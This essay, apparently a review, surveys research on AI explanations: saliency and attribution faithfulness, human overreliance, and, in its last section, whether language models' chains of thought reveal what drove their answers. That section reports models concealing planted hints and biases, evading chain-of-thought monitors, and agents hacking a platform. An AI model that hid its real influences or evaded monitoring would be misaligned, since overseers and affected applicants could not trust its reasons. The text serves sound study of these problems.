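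The separate verdicts had a stronger and more worrying effect. People who saw them rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, significantly less than the 41.9% rejected by people who didn't. When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, participants treated this as proof that the AI was right and followed it more, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

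These results fit the wider evidence. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction often doesn't improve decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite another, of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Their own participants also did worse than the 75% they would have got right by accepting all the AI's advice.

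### Why explanations persuade people

One proposed mechanism is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence without using its content, which would explain why empty explanations worked for the diet app. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants imagined they were trapped space explorers and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions, but one gave reasons in plain language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was, but they did not show why one action was better than another.

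People with a background in AI found the numbers the hardest explanation to understand, yet they rated the robot that used numbers as more intelligent. One said that maths had an "aura of intelligence", and many wrongly thought they could later use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour. People without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. So people with technical knowledge were still overconfident, but for a different reason. The participants only watched videos, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have acted on the robots' advice.

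The researchers who ran the experiment had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended harms "explainability pitfalls", to distinguish them from dark patterns, which designers create to trick people. They warn that a designer who learns about a pitfall could exploit it deliberately. They also argue that good intentions don't excuse a designer who never looked for pitfalls. A court or regulator that asked only whether a company meant to deceive its users would therefore miss much of the harm. To hold the company accountable, it would also need to ask whether the company had tested its explanations on the people who would use them. Ehsan and Riedl recommend such tests, along with training for designers and users, and resistance to incentives that put adoption first.

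Another mechanism is that checking takes effort, so a person who has to read a whole review to test the AI's answer may settle for the highlighted part. In a pilot experiment, Bansal and colleagues noticed that people could easily stop at a positive first sentence and miss a negative ending. A loan officer handling the file that contained someone else's debt could take the same shortcut, because "debt: −10" gives her no particular reason to look up the applicant's records.

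People also tend to trust reasoning that matches what they already believe. Jacovi and colleagues think this can produce warranted trust, but only if the user understands the model's true reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can match a loan officer's beliefs just as well. Explanations can also lead people to trust a system too little. In an image recognition experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) found that participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, even though they had watched it work. A company that wants people to adopt its system therefore has a reason to prefer plausible explanations, since a faithful explanation of a good model may put people off.

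### When explanations reduce overreliance

Some explanations do help people notice mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues' AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the words behind its answer improved people's performance by about 5%. Most of those reviews were easy for people to judge without the AI, so participants may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The flaw in the wolf detector that Ribeiro and colleagues tested may also have been easy to notice, since it takes little expertise to see that highlighted snow isn't part of a wolf.

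Explanations can also give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model's answers came with sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones. This is better than a general loss of trust, which would have lowered reliance on both. Broken links or junk pages presumably wouldn't help. Inconsistencies within an explanation also served as a warning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and conflicts between visual and written explanations made people more doubtful.

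The last finding seems to contradict Mishra and colleagues, whose participants ignored conflicting verdicts. This may be because a contradiction within an explanation looks like a mistake, while verdicts based on different evidence can reasonably differ. Participants in the Mishra study also had no way of knowing what a disagreement meant for the AI's reliability. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling users what it means, and explaining the conflict itself instead of making a separate case for each verdict.

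If checking takes too much effort, designers can make it easier. For the loan applicant, the screen could show the recorded debt of 20 next to the 8 that she reported, and an officer would probably notice the mismatch at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two broad ways to reduce overreliance: getting people to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the system is. "Cognitive forcing" takes the first approach by making it harder to accept advice without thinking. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces overreliance but makes more work for the user. A busy clinic might not accept the extra work.

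Bansal and colleagues showed people the case against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't help much if people can't work out a better one.

Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI, either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. People may be harder to sway when they already have an opinion, as many presumably do about Eurovision songs.

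The most favourable evidence comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. In one, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an AI that gave explanations, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two by revealing the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. It also concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, which seems right given the mixed results.

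### What this means for human oversight

Organisations often present a human decision-maker as a safeguard against an AI system's mistakes. Explanations make this claim more credible, because a person who sees the system's reasons appears able to judge them. The experiments give little support for relying on explanations in this way. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians failed as a safeguard against the biased model, making worse diagnoses with it than they had made without AI.

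Telling people to override the AI more often wouldn't fix this. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, and they were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right. A person who can recognise a systematic error affecting one group of patients or applicants is still valuable, because averages can hide such errors. This is true even if an organisation could raise its average accuracy by removing that person.

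In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that post hoc explanations for users have failed, and that expert communities should instead test and certify AI systems, much as they do medicines. Certification would help a hospital choose between models, but it would be less help to a doctor deciding whether a generally reliable model is wrong about one patient. The experiments with sources suggest that giving people something to check can help in such cases.

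Explanations can also create a risk for the person overseeing the AI. Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reasons to people like Herbert, the human resources manager. If those reasons make him more likely to accept a bad recommendation, he may be blamed for an error that the explanation helped to hide. It would be fairer for his employer to test beforehand whether he can catch such errors. The employer could mix known mistakes into his ordinary work, including mistakes that consistently affect one group, and compare how often he rejects good and bad recommendations with and without the explanations.

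## Whether feature attributions and saliency maps report how a decision was made

An explanation that misreports how a system works can mislead even a careful reader. With feature attributions, though, it is often unclear what a correct report would look like. Take the refused loan applicant, who scored 50 with an income of 30 and a recorded debt of 20. Her Shapley values came from comparing her with the average applicant, but the lender could instead compare her with someone it barely approved:

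| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with a barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The other applicant | Income 50, debt 10, score 80 | Income 32, debt 5, score 67 |
| Gap to explain | −30 | −17 |
| Due to income | −20 | −2 |
| Due to debt | −10 | −15 |

The main reason for the refusal changes from income to debt, although the formula and the applicant are the same. Both columns are correct because each divides up an actual difference between two scores. An attribution like this can be faithful only relative to a comparison, and the formula does not determine which comparison to use.

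### Why there is usually no answer key

A developer can list every multiplication a neural network performs, but the list doesn't show how to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. They compare the problem to sorting data into groups, where we can rule out bad groupings but there may be no fact about which of two sensible ones is more correct.

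This seems right about dividing credit, but some statements about a model are still objectively true or false. For example, anyone who can run the model can check whether the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 10 less.

Researchers have several ways to test whether an attribution is faithful:

- They build a model whose workings they already know, and check whether the explanation matches. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that such known answers are typically missing in real use.
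- They remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see how much worse the model does. One version retrains the model without those inputs, but then the researchers are testing a different model from the one that made the decision.
- They scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes too.
- They use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, and then run the model to find out.

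These tests can favour different methods. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. (Language models that state their reasons in prose need tests of their own.)

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

A network whose learned weights were replaced with random numbers would no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it relied on ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for several kinds of map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised one layer after another, starting from the output end, and measured how similar each new map was to the original.

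The plain gradient map changed, as it should. So did the map from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. In these tests, neither of the guided methods could have shown what the network had learned.

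Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had random weights, people could still make out the photographed bird in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative values, which indicates whether each pixel counted for or against the label, stopped correlating with the original map almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image stays visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

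In a second test, networks were trained to memorise shuffled labels. They got more than 95% of the training examples right, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in the image. If a model were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could hardly show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

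Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model. A doctor who sees the outline of a lung in a heat map might conclude that the system relied on the right part of the image, when the outline comes from the X-ray itself.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network's weights in some way. Failing them may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object. It also passed the test, because its maps for trained and random networks looked different. When a single object fills the picture, a good map may look much like the output of an edge detector.

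Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they randomised the whole network, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 is a perfect match, which suggests that it failed the test on that measure. But only about 11% of the most important patches were the same in both maps, close to the 10% expected by chance.

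*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that saliency maps for larger models are not consistently better at locating the object in the picture. But locating the object is a doubtful test of faithfulness. A faithful map of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow rather than the animal.

### When methods disagree

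Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods named different inputs as most important, or disagreed about the order or direction of the inputs' effects. They didn't mind if only the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. One recalled a loan refusal for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

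Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement by applying six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient methods) to models for four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about defendants to predict their COMPAS risk group. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. With news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

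For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the regions they scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement seemed to increase with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, so it may well be worst for the models people most need explained.

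Another 25 people, from universities and companies, compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. About a third of the time, they chose an explanation because of its method's theory or publication date, and about as often because it better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

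Data scientists who choose the explanation that matches their intuition favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a lending model relied on something strange, they might discard the explanation that revealed it.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The gradient and the Shapley values give different numbers for the refused loan, but both are right, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the Shapley values divide the gap between the model's output and a baseline among the features. But both appear on a chart labelled "feature importance", and the people in the study treated them as competing answers to the same question.

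*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare data scientists some confusion, and it might produce models that are easier to approximate. But two methods can agree and still both mislead a rejected applicant about what would help her application.

### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to changes in an input. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

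- The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison cases.
- If the model merely adds together separate functions of its inputs, each input's number depends only on its own function.
- At least some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood of the case that the user asks about.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood, as reasonably large neural networks can.

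SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the conditions on attribution methods. Under these conditions, any attribution for a case is compatible with any model behaviour near that case.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose two lenders turn income into points, and both compare the refused applicant with someone whose income is 50:

| Income | Points from lender A | Points from lender B |
|---|---|---|
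| 30 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 | 25 |
| 50 (the comparison) | 50 | 50 |

For both lenders, the attribution for income is 30 − 50 = −20. If the applicant raises her income to 35, she gains 5 points with lender A and loses 5 with lender B. The attribution depends only on the two ends of the curve, but she needs to know what happens just above 30.

Now suppose someone uses attributions to judge whether more income would help. Let p be the chance of correctly answering yes and q the chance of correctly answering no, each for the model on which the person does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

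p + q ≤ 1

and someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves p + q = 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and few lenders would knowingly use a rule like lender B's. A lender could also force the model never to lower a score when income rises, but then applicants would know without seeing any attribution that more income can't hurt them. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input.

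Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks to see whether the problem arises outside specially constructed examples. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used attributions to judge whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They then changed the input and ran the network to get the true answer.

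SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These results are stronger evidence against using SHAP to give advice than the theorem alone, although the networks were small and real lending models may be smoother.

The result matters for accountability because people may treat a small attribution as proof that an input made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that found Shapley values near zero for certain entry criteria and concluded that those criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. In general, that conclusion doesn't follow from the values. Likewise, a lender couldn't show that its model ignores an applicant's postcode by pointing to an attribution of zero.

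One remedy is to state the question precisely and run the model many times. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% would move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect such a move more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs. An investigator with access to a lender's model could probably run this check for a few inputs, but an applicant who has only a letter from the lender could not run it at all.

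### Irrelevant inputs with the highest scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, calculated exact Shapley values for models small enough to write out in full, so bad results could not be due to the estimation that SHAP software usually relies on. One of these models has four yes-or-no inputs and could represent a lender's software that sends a file to a human reviewer if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing.

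 The applicant is new and all her documents are there, so her file does not go to a reviewer.

For this applicant, being a new customer makes no difference, because the software wouldn't send an existing customer's complete file to a reviewer either. But if any one of her documents were missing, it would send her file to a reviewer. Yet being new gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each document gets −0.12. This is because 3 of the 16 possible combinations of inputs lead to a review, and all three involve new customers. Learning that she is new therefore doubles the expected chance of a review, from 3/16 to 3/8, even though her documents rule out a review.

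Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision. In this example, the three documents alone guarantee the decision. They then checked every model with four yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs, except the two that always give the same answer, for a total of 65,534 models. In 61.7% of them, at least one case had an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input ranked first, as in this example.

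These percentages are shares of all possible models, weighted equally, and include any model with at least one bad case out of 16. They therefore don't measure how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Misrankings occurred in about 10% of individual cases.

The SHAP value of 0.17 is correct, because new customers do face more reviews than average. But it describes how an applicant's case compares with others. An applicant who asks why her file wasn't reviewed wants to know what determined that decision, and she would probably take the largest number to be the main reason.

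*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant input gets the highest SHAP score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simpler example with a numerical output. When the first of two inputs is on, the model always returns 1. When it is off, the model returns 1.5 if the second input is on and −0.5 if it is off. If both are on, the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25.

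SHAP defines v(S), the value of knowing only some of the inputs, as an expected output, and Létoffé and colleagues blame this definition for the flaws. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) looked for better definitions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) says the new ones remove all the reported flaws. One approach sets v(S) to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the decision and to 0 if they don't. In the documents example, each document then gets one third and being new gets zero, as the applicant would expect.

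*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that corrected scores of this kind can depend on an exponential number of minimal sets, so calculating them for a large model may be impractical. The corrected scores also no longer show how an applicant compares with other people, which regulators sometimes want to know.

### Reasons that change when the model is retrained

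An attribution can correctly describe which inputs a model relies on, even if that reliance arose by chance during training. Training often starts from a random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. A different seed can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different inputs, especially when two inputs contain much the same information.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order all at once. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the model is trained 20 times, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

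They recommend averaging the attributions from at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but less suitable for a refused applicant, because her refusal came from only one of those models and the average may not describe it. She might reasonably object that her lender's stated reason depended on a random number, but that objection applies to the model as much as to the explanation.

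### An explainer with an interest in the outcome

Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning about selective explanations applies to a lender answering a refused applicant, but not to a developer debugging a model. Bordt and colleagues call the lender's situation adversarial and the developer's cooperative. They argue that post hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial situations because the lender has so much freedom to choose which explanation to give.

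The lender can choose which explanation method to use. When Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about a person's income, the methods gave different results for which input mattered most. The lender can also choose among counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in a standard set of German credit records.

The choice of model can also affect the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. In another experiment, the SHAP explanations of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

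Finally, the lender can choose the comparison data. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two groups of people, such as men and women. Comparing a person only with their own group, instead of with everybody, moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. This is the same switch as in the loan example, and the lender could make it without saying anything false.

Each of these choices could have a respectable technical reason, and none requires tampering. Researchers have also shown that dishonest developers can make explanations hide what a model relies on. An outsider might eventually expose that deception, but would find it much harder to argue that a lender should have used a different comparison group.

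Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. They regard the explanations as redundant for such an examiner, who would need the same access even to check that the explanations relate to the model at all.

This argument is convincing when the examiner already knows what to test. It goes too far if an explanation could suggest a test the examiner hadn't thought of, although a lender with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer that explanation. It also doesn't help applicants, who usually can't run the model. In practice, it matters more to them whether someone can limit the lender's choices.

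### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could require a lender to choose its explanation method, settings and comparison before it sees any applications, and to use them for every applicant. The lender could then no longer choose reasons because they were harder to dispute, blaming income in one letter and debt in the next. It might still make convenient choices at the start, so it would be safer for the regulator to set or at least approve them.

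The right comparison depends on what people want to know. Comparing an applicant with the average applicant is reasonable if she asks why her score is unusually low, but comparing her with someone who was barely approved is better if she asks what separated her from people who got loans. Where the law requires lenders to give reasons, it also partly determines which of these questions they must answer.

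Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They argue that no method is free of assumptions, and group the assumptions into five choices:

- what it means for an input to be missing;
- which case or cases to compare with;
- which path to follow from the comparison to the case;
- which altered copies of the case count as close to it;
- what quantity to pass back through the network.

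Not every choice applies to every method. For the loan, the important entry would be the comparison applicant. An auditor who knew which applicant was used could reproduce the −20 and −10 and try the alternative. The loan applicant would gain less from a technical checklist, but if the lender told her in one plain sentence whom it had compared her with, she would at least know that another comparison was possible.

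Fixing the method in advance and disclosing every setting would not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues found. A lender could do both and still send applicants numbers that don't show whether more income would help them.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin would avoid these problems by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, argues that nobody should use a black box for such decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it probably never is. It criticizes most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build an interpretable model. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

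The loan example supports her. If the lender publishes its formula and shows the applicant the recorded figures, the applicant can calculate the score, see what would raise it, and notice if the recorded debt is wrong. None of this requires knowing whether income or debt was the "main" reason. The choice of comparison matters only when someone wants to rank the factors in the formula.

This works only if people can follow the model and the lender lets them see it. A formula with two inputs is easy to follow, but one with 60 might not be. For images, designers have to build interpretable parts into a more complex network, and the resulting explanations still need testing. In *qZACH-ViT*, for example, the map that scored high for similarity after randomisation was one the researchers had built into the model.

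Interpretable models also leave the lender free to choose which model to use. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them with an explainer who had something to hide. Correlated inputs are also a problem for interpretable models. The analysis by Caraker and colleagues implies that the lasso, a common way to build short linear formulas, can give all the weight to one of two correlated inputs and none to the other. An applicant who read such a formula could correctly conclude that the lender used her income and ignored her debt ratio when scoring her. But with slightly different training data, the lender might have had an equally accurate formula that used her debt ratio and ignored her income.

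## Whether a language model's stated reasons can serve as an account

Feature attributions come from applying a separate method to a model, but a language model can also write its own reasons. If a lender asks one to assess an applicant with a debt of 20, it might reply that she owes too much for her income. A bank manager could give the same reason, and unlike a chart of Shapley values, it applies a standard to her case. But the model can produce a fitting reason for a refusal even if that reason played no part in the decision.

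A language model can write its reasons before or after it decides. In a chain of thought, it writes out steps before its answer. The model predicts each next word from the text so far, including those steps, so they can influence the decision. A rationale written after the decision can't have influenced it, although it may still be accurate.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that methods like LIME and SHAP become impractical for models with billions of parameters. This makes the model's own written reasoning an attractive substitute. They see a paradox in that chains of thought may increase users' trust because they are plausible, even when they are unfaithful.

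### How written reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can misreport how a model reached its answer. Researchers need a different test for each:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit it. To test for this, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
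- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter or cut the text and see whether the answers get worse, as they should if the content matters.
- The model may encode information in its choice or order of words. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

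*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some direct evidence of the first problem. It describes research that used tools to inspect models' internals and found that some models had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

### Tests with planted hints

Most of the evidence comes from planting hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they read its chain of thought. Reasoning that argues for C from the chemistry and never mentions the professor has left out something that probably changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is

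(switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the approach to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They planted cues such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

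Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't assume that a detailed explanation is a faithful one. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

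Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Share of switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
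|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The reasoning was least likely to mention pressure to be consistent or to defer to an expert. Loan files could easily create similar pressure, for example through a note that a senior colleague would refuse the application or a record that the lender had refused it before.

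The exact rates deserve little weight. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and he counted acknowledgements more generously. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Either way, the reasoning quite often left out something that had changed the answer.

Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought and then a separate final answer, which may reveal even less to the user about what influenced the model. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the information. Some final answers may have been too brief to include it, but a refused applicant who receives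 only the final answer still wouldn't learn what influenced the decision.

### Loans and job applications

Exam questions with planted hints are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven language models. They had another language model suggest factors that might matter, and made pairs of applications that differed in only one factor. If a factor has no influence, the decisions that differ within pairs should favor each version about equally often, so a clear imbalance over many pairs shows that the factor influenced the decisions. They classed an influential factor as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

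Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning never cited religion. In both cases it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

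A single pair like this doesn't prove that religion decided the case, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of applications. The hiring effects were similar in size, mostly around three to five percentage points, and tended to favour women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. They tested models from 2025, and the reasoning cited the factor in most of the combinations of factor and model that they didn't flag.

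The debt example is still troubling for a refused applicant, because she would have found nothing false in either letter. Each would have cited her real debt and a relevant standard. She could have discovered the problem only by seeing how the model treated someone else with the same finances.

A model's stated reasons can also differ between groups even when its decisions hardly do. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real American mortgage applications without telling them anyone's race. A model from the company Mistral made almost the same decisions for applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods as for others, but gave the minority-neighbourhood applications more reasons for denial, and different ones. An auditor who checked only approval rates would have missed the difference in reasons. Instructing models to avoid bias didn't consistently help, and it made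 them more likely to give minority-neighbourhood applicants the reason "Other", which is very hard to contest.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence if a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A person who has to write down intermediate results to multiply two long numbers leaves a record of the calculation, and a language model planning a complicated fraud may leave a similar record. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this argument. Reasoning that is not wholly faithful may still alert someone to misconduct. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running.

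This argument is convincing for long tasks with many steps, but a loan decision may not be one. A model can probably refuse an applicant who owes 20 without writing anything first. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even a necessary chain of thought may omit some of what influenced the answer. A model might have to write out the debt ratio to calculate it, and still be influenced by a sentence about religion. A chain of thought, like other explanations, is therefore more useful for revealing a problem than for ruling one out.

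Newer models' chains of thought may also reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But it concluded that auditors need techniques that examine more than the chain of thought.

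Davies and Bearman report that Astra can also complete many more tasks without any chain of thought, which directly weakens the argument from necessity. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained readable and informative. In recent tests, Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of tests for the different ways reasoning can be unfaithful.

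Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model for writing about misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but continue it. Research models can already do some of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which could be more efficient. But developers may be able to prevent stated reasoning from becoming less reliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to produce reasoning that others can monitor, and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers can sometimes make reasoning more efficient without making it less faithful or harder to monitor.

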